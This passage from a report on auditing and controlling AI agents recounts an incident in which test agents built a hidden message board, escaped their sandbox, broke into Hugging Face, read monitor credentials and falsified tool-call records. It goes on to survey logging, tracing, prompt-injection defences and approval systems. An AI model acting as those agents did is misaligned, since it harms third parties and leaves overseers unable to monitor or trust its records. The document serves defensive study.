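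On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI explains in its later technical report that the agents didn't need a security flaw to do this. They wrote the messages using a shared credential that OpenAI had given them to fetch packages, and the service was not built to keep its users' activity separate. A firewall around the test machines would have recorded connections to a permitted destination, and each connection could have matched a tool call.

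OpenAI had warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic brought the package service down late on July 4. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and security testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of this response were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. Some employees had interpreted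 the evidence correctly in June, but it did not reach the people deciding whether it was safe to restart, a problem that more logging would not have fixed.

Events after the rebuild show that a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a path is closed. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached a public website. That same day they set up a new message board, this time without needing to log in, so removing the shared credential had not closed the channel. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and used credentials they found exposed online to get out of the test environment and, between July 11 and 13, break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

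Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether any OpenAI data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package service, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but their access to the credentials meant the tool was hardly independent of them.

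OpenAI made the connection on July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation. The two companies had to compare records to establish that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI's own transcripts must already have contained much of the attack, but apparently nobody had yet read them with Hugging Face in mind.

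OpenAI's repairs resemble the procedure for finding open paths. OpenAI first denied all outbound traffic from these environments and later removed the package service from them. It is now restricting outbound access to approved destinations, adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, and building automated probes to test whether the controls work. In its first account, it accepted that strict controls would slow its research.

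#### What each party could reconstruct

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected the attack by correlating signals from its security monitoring. It then used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which let it work out the order of events, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company could not tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody could download.

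Hugging Face built its later, fuller timeline by matching its own platform logs with some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from a third party's computer that the agents had used as a base. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). This was partly luck, because Hugging Face would have recovered much less if the agents had deleted their logs as they went.

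Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days working at OpenAI, where they could read the agents' reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the right answers but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. A record of the agents' actions without their reasoning is consistent with either motive.

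Wijk and colleagues also did a reconciliation like the one in the invented firewall case, but at a much larger scale. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, posted by about 1,200 agents, and a separate set of about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They traced 93 to an exact tool call and six to an agent but not to a particular call, and found no author for the remaining message.

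From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages without an author in the transcripts. The tracing is also in some doubt because a language model did it, and that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the attack.

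The exercise was most useful for exposing a gap in earlier evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tracing messages back to their authors showed that these transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, which a reader could not have known from the transcripts alone.

Even the larger set of transcripts gave no time for individual actions, so the investigators estimated times from moments when an agent saw a clock. The estimates they could check were typically within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. They also estimated that 3–4% of the agents' activity after finding the board was lost when the agents' environments reset to an earlier state.

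The most serious defect was falsified tool calls, which appeared in about 7% of the transcripts. In these calls, the transcript showed a different command from the one the machine had run, or output that the command had not produced. Wijk and colleagues found small experiments that were easy to recognize, but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those graders and monitors use a different log from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Either way, once an agent controls the machine that executes its calls, the harness can record only the commands it sends to that machine and the responses it receives, so showing what actually ran requires a record made somewhere the agent does not control.

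## Designing tools so that the record shows what was done

A mediator that no agent can bypass still records only what each call contains. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries a database. If the log records the query but not its arguments or the data it returned, the action is covered but not recoverable. They measure coverage with the action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and recoverability with record fidelity, the share of necessary fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. Fidelity depends on both what the harness stores and how the tools are designed, because the harness cannot record a recipient's address if the call doesn't contain it.

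### One email through three interfaces

Suppose the office agent has to email a customer about their account. If it has a typed tool, meaning one with a fixed set of named inputs, the record might look like this:

```
time:    14:02:10
tool:    send_email
to:      customer@example.com
body:    (the full text)
result:  accepted by mail server
```

The record of a `send_email` call shows the address, the text and that the mail server accepted the message, but not why the agent wrote to this customer. It also describes only the request, and the tool may have done more. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, points out that inspecting a call's arguments doesn't reveal what the tool's code does, so a malicious tool can pass the inspection and still start other programs or open files it shouldn't. If `send_email` also forwarded a copy to its developer, the record would look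 the same.

The agent could instead send the email by running a script with a general code tool:

```
time:    14:02:10
tool:    run_code
code:    row = db.get("customers", 4471)
         text = open("draft.txt").read()
         mail.send(row["email"], text)
result:  finished without errors
```

The code's purpose is clear, but the record contains neither the address nor the text, because the script fetched both when it ran. If somebody has since corrected the customer's entry, or the agent has overwritten `draft.txt`, a reader cannot tell from the log what was sent or to whom. With one more line, the script could have emailed every customer in the database, and the log would still contain a single call.

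An agent that operates the mail program through its screen leaves a third kind of record:

```
time:    14:02:10
tool:    left_click
input:   x = 1184, y = 652
result:  done
```

A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a record of a click and its screen position alone. A screenshot from just before the click might show a Send button at that position, the recipient's name, and as much of the message as fits in the window. The reviewer would have to get the rest from records of the agent's earlier typing, which may be incomplete because the agent could have typed "cust" and accepted the mail program's suggestion.

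All three logs have perfect coverage, because each has an entry for the only action. If an auditor needs the time, the recipient, the text and the outcome, the typed call has a fidelity of 4/4, while the script and the click each have 1/4. The script's record is still slightly more useful than the click's, because it names the database row and the file where an investigator should look.

### Narrow tools and general ones

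Each argument to a typed tool has a known meaning, so a call can be checked before it runs as well as reviewed afterward. Brooker's cap on refunds works only because the refund tool has a field for the amount. A shop that let its agent issue refunds through a shell, the text interface for running any program on a machine, would have no such field to check.

The drawback is that the agent can do only what somebody has built a tool for. Coding agents in particular need to run programs that nobody listed in advance. The developer Willison (2025) reported in *Code execution with MCP* that he had stopped using packaged tools with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries did the same jobs more effectively.

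But a general tool makes harmful actions look ordinary. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that reads a planted instruction, sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outsider and deletes the project's history. The agent has the developer's access to files, shell and network, so the logs contain only "a sequence of seemingly legitimate tool invocations". A coding agent might read a file, make a web request or delete a folder in the course of normal work.

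Some tools can do more than their descriptions suggest. Anthropic's developer page *Programmatic tool calling* uses as its running example a tool called `query_database`, whose only argument is a command in the database language SQL. The tool's description mentions only returning rows, but SQL can also delete them. Unless the tool's database account is read-only, a reviewer has to examine each command to find out whether it changed anything.

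Operators can combine different kinds of tools. The office agent could have typed tools for email and payments, plus a code tool with no network access or credentials. Its scripts could analyze data, but sending anything would require a call to `send_email`. The log would be vague about the analysis but precise about the email, where precision probably matters more.

### Tools called from inside code

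Since late 2025, developers have been moving towards agents that call typed tools from inside scripts. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* explains why, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In one example, a user asks an agent to fetch the transcript of a sales meeting and attach it to a customer's entry in another system. With ordinary tool calls, the model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again as an argument to the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A script can copy the transcript between the two systems without the model reading it. In another example, letting the agent load only the tool descriptions it needed reduced token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

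Whether these inner calls reach the log depends on how the script makes them. In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the script runs in an isolated container. When it calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses, and the developer's application receives a normal tool-call block with an extra field that identifies the script. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the script continues. If a script looks up the expenses of 20 employees, the log can hold 20 entries, each linked to that script, and a mediator can refuse any of the calls. If the office agent's email script had called `send_email` this way, the log would contain the actual address and text as well as the code.

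The script pauses only when it calls a declared tool, so the application receives no block when the script opens a file in the container or does a calculation. Anthropic's strict mode, which holds a model's arguments to the declared format, does not support tools called from code, so the mediator should validate the arguments itself. Code cannot call tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector.

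Human approval also becomes harder to handle. A waiting script times out after about four minutes, and Anthropic notes that the model then typically retries the call. If a colleague approves the first email after ten minutes and then approves the retry, the customer gets two emails. A mediator that holds calls for review would need to cancel calls whose scripts have timed out, or treat the retry as the same request.

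A complete record of inner calls can also mislead a reviewer about what the model knew. Smyth and colleagues' count of touched files works only if every tool result goes to the model. When a script calls the tools, the results go to the script, and the model sees only what the script prints. An agent's script could fetch all 40 files in a review and print only three file names, yet a reviewer looking at the tool results could conclude that the model had read every file. The log therefore needs to mark which results entered the prompt.

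Two designs in Anthropic's post create further problems for record-keeping. In one, the software that connects the agent to its tools replaces customers' email addresses with placeholders before the model sees them, and restores the real addresses in the outgoing call. This protects privacy, but a log of what the model reads and writes would contain placeholders instead of the addresses. In the other, the agent saves working code as functions for later use. A script from June might be one line that calls a function written in March, so the log has to preserve the version of the function that ran.

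*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, links the records of the model's output, the tool call, the lower-level operations and any human decision. It also checks whether the explanation of an action has all the entries it should and lists any that are missing. The links show which step belonged to which call, but *Agent libOS* does not claim that they show why the agent acted.

### Tracing at the level of the operating system

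Much of what a script does involves no declared tool. But to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, it must still make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's core, the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records these calls with small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, captures the agent's exchanges with its model in unencrypted form, and matches the two. It attributes a system call to the agent if the call comes from a process the agent started, follows a model response within a fraction of a second, or involves a file name, address or command from that response.

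In one test of AgentSight, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. The tool merged 521 raw events into 37, few enough for a person to read, and a second language model identified the attack from them. Tracing slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average, though this average comes from only three runs of each task.

This kind of matching fails when the effect comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and adds it to the machine's schedule. An hour later the scheduler, which the agent did not start, runs the script and opens a connection to the attacker. AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label inside the kernel. The label passes to any file the agent writes, and from the file to any program that later opens it. In the group's test, the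 label linked the connection to the request that produced the script, and running time increased by up to 8%. Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks and have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or go missing.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared kernel tracing with an application log. In the test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. The log from Langfuse, a commonly used tracing product, did not extend beyond the agent's application, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. The researchers had designed the task to produce that chain, so the result shows that the method works but gives little indication of how often it would be needed. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to running time. It does not record prompts or network destinations, and it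 can lose its labels when the machine restarts. For the email script, it could show that a program had read `draft.txt` but not that the program then contacted a mail server.

Raw system calls are hard to read, so Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, translate them into 11 named actions such as "copy" and "upload". Their example shows why the text of a command can be a poor record:

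1. An agent uploads a status report to an outside site, which the rules allow.
2. It copies a confidential inventory over the report.
3. It runs the same upload command again.

The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks the inventory. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests until it has checked the resulting actions. Tether marks the report as confidential only after the inventory is copied into it, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

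On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope leaves out actions that Tether cannot trace in detail, including database queries, and the office agent keeps its customer records in a database. Tether also has to guess how data flows inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed between them. This assumption is sensible for blocking, but an investigator should look for other evidence to confirm such an entry.

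### Declaring what a tool can change

A reviewer with a thousand calls to read will want to start with those that changed something. Developers can help by declaring whether each tool only reads data or also writes it, and the harness can copy that declaration into the record of each call. The declaration is more useful if reading and writing are split into separate tools. If one tool both looks up and edits customer accounts, every call to it has to count as a write, but with separate tools the reviewer can set aside the lookups, which are most of the calls.

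A tool's declared capabilities can be wrong, so several groups check them against what the tool does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that examines a tool's code and description before deployment, reports risky capabilities, and can also run the tool in a sandbox. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) relies more on running tools, and reports when material from a file or the environment appears in output that the model will read. It uses declared capabilities when it cannot run a tool fully. Test runs show only what a tool did on the inputs tried, so they might miss a tool that writes to a file only on other inputs.

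*AgentKernel* enforces the declaration instead. Before a tool starts, the system combines the tool's declared needs with the agent's permissions into a list of allowed system calls, and the kernel restricts the tool and any programs it starts to those calls. A tool declared read-only would then fail if it tried to write, assuming the list correctly distinguishes reading from writing. This protects the local machine better than outside services, because a program that reads a web page and one that submits an order both open a connection and send data, and their system calls may be much the same.

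### Agents that work through a screen

Some programs can only be used through a graphical interface, so an agent has to click and type. In Anthropic's *Tool reference*, each tool call for this kind of work contains the name of the action, such as taking a screenshot, and its parameters. The model can send several calls at once for the application to run in order. Unless the harness takes its own screenshot before each step, a reviewer may not be able to see what was on the screen when the agent clicked in the middle of a batch.

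Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording the clicked element, or its coordinates, with a link to the screenshot the model was given. The element's label also matters. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), Zhang, Yang and Xu found that a filter could not identify what an agent had clicked when the log identified elements only by number. The harness can often get the label from the web page's underlying structure or from the operating system's description of the window. If neither is available, software can try to recognize the element from the screenshot afterwards.

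A recorded label such as "Send" would make the third email record readable, though the record still wouldn't contain the recipient. The page's author also chooses the label, and a hostile author can put "Cancel" on a button that submits a form. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which agents clicked on deceptive pop-ups in most trials. The label is good evidence of what the agent was shown, but the service's own log is better evidence of what the click did.

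Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand recorded steps produces about half a megabyte of text records, while full screenshots of the same run take hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes. A company with a million such runs a day would store half a terabyte of text daily, or at least hundreds of terabytes of images. A harness can sometimes save space on command output by fetching the original again later, but it can't fetch a screen that has since changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only the relevant part of each image, or only the differences between one image and the next. For the email, a crop around the Send button would leave out the recipient's name, which is at the top of the window.

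### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues looked for signs of how well public agent projects meet the basic conditions for an audit. They used a code scanner's report on six well-known projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes the scanner, which reads code without running it, treats a model's output as untrusted, and looks for places where that output reaches a tool unchecked. The scanner produced 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the model without validating it.

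These figures are only indirect evidence about auditability, because the scanner checked for security flaws and did not examine logs. A project with no findings might still keep no records, and a shell tool that runs whatever the model writes is a security risk even if the harness records every command and traces every effect. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unvalidated inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, but this seems too strong, because an exact copy of a dangerous command is still an accurate record of it. However, a tool that accepts any text tends to produce entries like the one for the email script, which an auditor may be unable to interpret without further evidence.

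Nian and colleagues call the result a lower bound, but that depends on the findings being real, and the scanner placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. They acknowledge that their own group built the scanner and that they examined no commercial systems. USC's *agent-audit* page, which presents the scanner to developers, describes its checks as a complement to auditing agents while they run. The group has not yet done the more direct test of having each agent carry out known actions and counting how many an auditor could reconstruct from its log.

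## Checking authority before a call runs

A harness can log the same entry for an email before or after sending it, but a mediator can stop the email only before it is sent. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize customer feedback. A prompt injection in the feedback leads the model to request a database command that reads the users table and then deletes a table called `audit_log`. Tracing products can record the command only once the agent has attempted it, when the evidence in `audit_log` may already be gone. A mediator can refuse the command, or hold it for a person to review, before it changes the database.

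### How Aegis handles a call

Aegis consists of a small library inside the agent's program and a separate gateway. When the model's response contains a tool call, the library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and pauses the agent. The gateway then takes these steps:

1. It extracts every piece of text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If there is more text than it can process, it marks the call as suspicious, so an attacker cannot hide a command by burying it.
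2. It compares the text with 22 patterns, which cover such things as malicious database commands, paths to password files and personal information. Content counts for more than the tool's name, so a harmless name does not make a dangerous call look safe.
3. It checks the call against the operator's rules about what the arguments may contain.
4. It allows calls that it rates as low or medium risk, blocks those that break a rule, and holds those that it rates as high or critical risk.

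A reviewer sees a held call's full arguments and the reasons for its rating, and has five minutes to decide while the agent waits. For the office agent's email, the reviewer could read the address and the whole message. The operator might need to make an exception for `send_email`, though, because the patterns for personal information include email addresses and every call to that tool contains one.

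Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues assembled from published techniques. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation used earlier for 300 test actions gives an upper bound on the miss rate of

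1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06

Even if future attacks were random draws from the same population as these 48, the result would not rule out a miss rate of about 6% at 95% confidence. Only two of the attacks tried to send data out, which is the main worry for the office agent, and catching both does not rule out a miss rate of 78%. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack. At the same false-alarm rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 wrongly flagged.

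Aegis's patterns detect suspicious content, so they can miss a call that looks harmless but isn't authorized. For example, a polite email telling one customer about another's late payments might match no pattern.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from what the agent has permission to do. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each with a tool's name and conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. In simplified form, the office agent's policy might be:

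```
allow read_record   customer = 4471
allow send_email    to = customer@example.com, body = anything
```

If a prompt injection tells the agent to forward the record to an attacker, the call fails however persuasive the injection was, because no rule allows that address. Many agents lack this protection. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use but did not check argument values by default.

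Rules this narrow have to change with every task, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose updates as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions about formulas, compares each update with the existing rules. Updates that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any update that adds one needs approval. An update that swaps one permission for another must count as adding one, or an attacker could use swaps to get around the check. A prompt injection may fool the model that drafts the rules, but it cannot silently give the agent a new permission unless the operator has set Progent to approve every addition automatically.

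On AgentDojo, a widely used set of tasks for testing prompt injection, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. About 6% of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write, and that Progent does not address attacks on what the agent tells its user.

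### Tracking where data came from

The rule for `send_email` accepts any text as the body, so it would not stop the agent from sending the right customer somebody else's details. To catch that, a mediator needs to know where the text came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design from Microsoft that labels data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from the data inherits its labels.

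Suppose that staff and customer A may read A's record, and staff and customer B may read B's. If the agent writes a text using both records, its permitted readers are those who may read both:

{staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}

FIDES can require that every recipient of a message be permitted to read it, so it would block emailing this text to either customer. A separate rule allows consequential actions only when no untrusted data influenced them.

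In a simple agent, the rule about trust would block much useful work, because everything the model writes after reading one outside email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind placeholders. The model can pass a placeholder to another tool without reading what it stands for, and a second model, which has no tools, can summarize the hidden text. The office agent could then take the recipient from the employee's request and put a summary of the outside service's reply in the body of the message. The policy would require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted body.

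With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, attacks succeeded even though the data was still hidden.

CaMeL, a related design, tags each value an agent handles with its origin. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a CaMeL-style program that replies to the sender of an email containing hidden instructions. The instructions cannot change the reply's subject or body. But the program has to extract the recipient's address from the untrusted email, so the address stays marked as untrusted and a policy can block its use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that simply permits email, where a prompt injection could still leak data in a plausible message.

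For the office agent's email, the two approaches lead to different decisions:

| The proposed email | Rules over names and arguments | Tracking where data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to an address from a prompt injection | Refuse, unless a rule allows any address | Refuse, because the address is untrusted |
| Goes to the right customer with another customer's details | Allow, because the body can be any text | Refuse, if both records have correct labels |
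| Goes to the right customer with false claims from a web page | Allow | Allow, if the policy accepts an untrusted body |
| Goes to the right customer when the employee wanted only a draft | Refuse, if this task's rules leave out sending | Allow, if only trusted data influenced the call |

Tracking depends on someone labeling the records correctly. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that FIDES restricts only direct flows of data, so data can still leak through hidden channels, such as which queries the office agent makes and when.

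### Whose authority the agent is using

A mediator also has to determine whose permissions apply. Suppose a junior employee who isn't allowed to see salary records asks the office agent to email a summary of them. If the agent's own account can read every record, the database will accept the agent's request. Security researchers call it a confused deputy problem when an intermediary uses authority that the person asking does not have. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which an outsider's text leads the agent to use the user's authority.

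Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the person to the company that runs the agent, then to the main agent, any sub-agents, and finally the service that acts. At each step the authority should stay the same or shrink. The mediator also needs the history of the information behind the call. Even if an employee has properly authorized the agent to send email, that authorization should not cover an email prompted by a stranger's web page.

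For a service to check any of this, each agent needs a token that shows on whose behalf it is acting, as well as its own identity. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft written for the internet standards process that has since expired, describe how this could work. Each agent has a short-lived credential tied to a secret key, so a copy of the credential is useless without the key. When an agent gives part of its task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives a narrower authorization and joins the recorded chain, from which nobody may remove earlier names. A sub-agent that drafts the office email might have a token like this:

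```
on behalf of:  employee 88
acting:        office-agent > drafting-agent
may:           read customer 4471
expires:       14:10
```

If the drafting agent tried to send mail, the mail service could refuse and log which agent had asked. With a shared credential, like the one in the OpenAI incident, the log would identify only the account. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also want a record of every permission change, including expirations and withdrawals, so that an auditor can work out which permissions were in force at 14:02.

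Delegation can make a request look more authorized than it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about an automated approver for the company's coding agent, explains that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would normally be. If a check covers only the sub-agent, every task appears to come from the user. Anthropic therefore runs a check before the main agent hands over the work, when it is still clear that the agent chose the task.

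### Counting how often an agent uses an approval

An agent with the right identity and a genuine approval can still act on that approval twice. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use token and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation is lost. The agent can't tell whether the money moved, so it requests the transfer again. The system issues a new token under the same approval, and a second $500 leaves the account even though each token was used only once.

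Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and found that the agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. The experiment made the outcome uncertain in every run, so the rate should be lower in ordinary use. In a separate test, Progent allowed all the repeat executions because a second identical transfer fits the rules as well as the first.

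The solution is to attach the count to the approval instead of to the token. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, stores one record for each approved action and the user's confirmation of it, along with *b*, the number of times the action may run. Before a call runs, the system marks one execution as taken, in a way that prevents two simultaneous requests from both claiming it. It also gives the call a fixed key and reuses that key for any retry. A cooperating service recognizes the key and returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Then, for any approval,

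side effects ≤ calls admitted ≤ executions issued ≤ *b*

The first inequality depends on the service. If the mail server ignores the key and the system crashes after sending an email but before receiving confirmation, a retry will send the email again. *PACE* (2026) handles this case by saving a record just before sending each call. If the record is missing after a crash, the system never sent the call and can safely retry. If the record is there, the system does not retry automatically, because the action may already have happened.

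Shah and Kathrotia want these counts stored outside the prompt, along with the approvals themselves. If the session's history were the only record that the agent had used its approval, rolling back a failed attempt could make the approval look unused.

The system also has to recognize when two calls amount to the same action. When Xu and colleagues tested equivalent calls written in different ways, 13.9% escaped detection, and matching rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9%. The system needs accurate tool descriptions too. When the researchers falsely marked tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of the security test cases ended in an unsafe execution.

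### What a person's approval is worth

Each of these systems can send difficult decisions to a person, but people approve nearly everything. Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

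The same announcement describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. They had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, an operator who relies on a person to catch rare dangerous calls should expect that person to miss many of them.

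Auto mode, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or just under 90%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its earlier results on a harder problem were worse. The automated approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some code changes does not authorize overwriting the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

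Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge a call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31 (some reports had both problems). Approving a routine-looking prompt to run `python3 setup.py` authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

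People do object when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many of those rejections may concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. A company could have its employees approve the office agent's plan once, then show them the recipient and full text only for unusual or especially sensitive emails. The mediator would still have to check each call against the approved plan, because the agent may depart from it.

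Operators should also be careful about treating past approvals as permission for future calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising by interruption works for a long coding task, where someone can catch a mistake before it spreads, but not for an email that has already been sent.

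### Limits on assigning responsibility

A logged approval shows that someone clicked a button, but not whether that person should bear the blame. Even identifying everyone involved can be hard. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, whose add-on calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an auditor can see who made the request but can't tell who started the task or that the agent chose the add-on during the run.

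A complete chain may still not settle the matter. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that for some arrangements of people and agents, no way of dividing responsibility meets all four of these requirements:

- Only participants whose actions affected the outcome bear responsibility.
- No participant's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what that participant did and knew at the time.
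- At least one participant's share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The result concerns loops in which people and agents influence each other, as when a colleague rejects the office agent's draft, the agent rewords it, and the colleague approves the new version. Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop. Let Λ be the autonomy of its least autonomous agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure combines how far the agent acts outside human approval with how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Under the model's assumptions, there are outcomes that only the loop's members affect and that none of them can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. The members' shares can then total at most *n*(1 − Λ). For them to add up to 1,

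*n*(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, so Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

With one colleague and one agent, the limit is 0.5. If the agent's autonomy is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.4 unassigned. Better logs would not change this, because the limit depends on what the participants could foresee at the time, not on what an auditor learns later.

The proof relies heavily on the foresight requirement, which is questionable. Taken literally, it means that someone who knowingly takes a one-in-six chance of injuring a stranger can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the rest, even though no AI agent or loop was involved. Most people would hold that person fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga also note that courts can already hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, which avoids the need for shares that add up to 1. They tested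 their predictions only on simulated groups, and a company would struggle to measure Λ for a real agent.

Shah and Kathrotia separate tracing a technical failure from assigning legal or organizational responsibility. In the office example, the log might show that the agent mixed up two customers' records and that a colleague approved the email with the full text on screen. Responsibility for the disclosure could lie with the colleague, the company or the agent's supplier, depending on their duties and contracts as well as the log.

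## Deciding what to record

When the complaint about the office agent's email arrives, the investigator can use only the fields that somebody chose to store before the run. Nian and colleagues therefore work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, ν, *r*, σ)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, ν is the finding that the agent complied with or violated a rule, *r* is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence from alteration. The five dimensions of auditability correspond to the different kinds of evidence these entries require.

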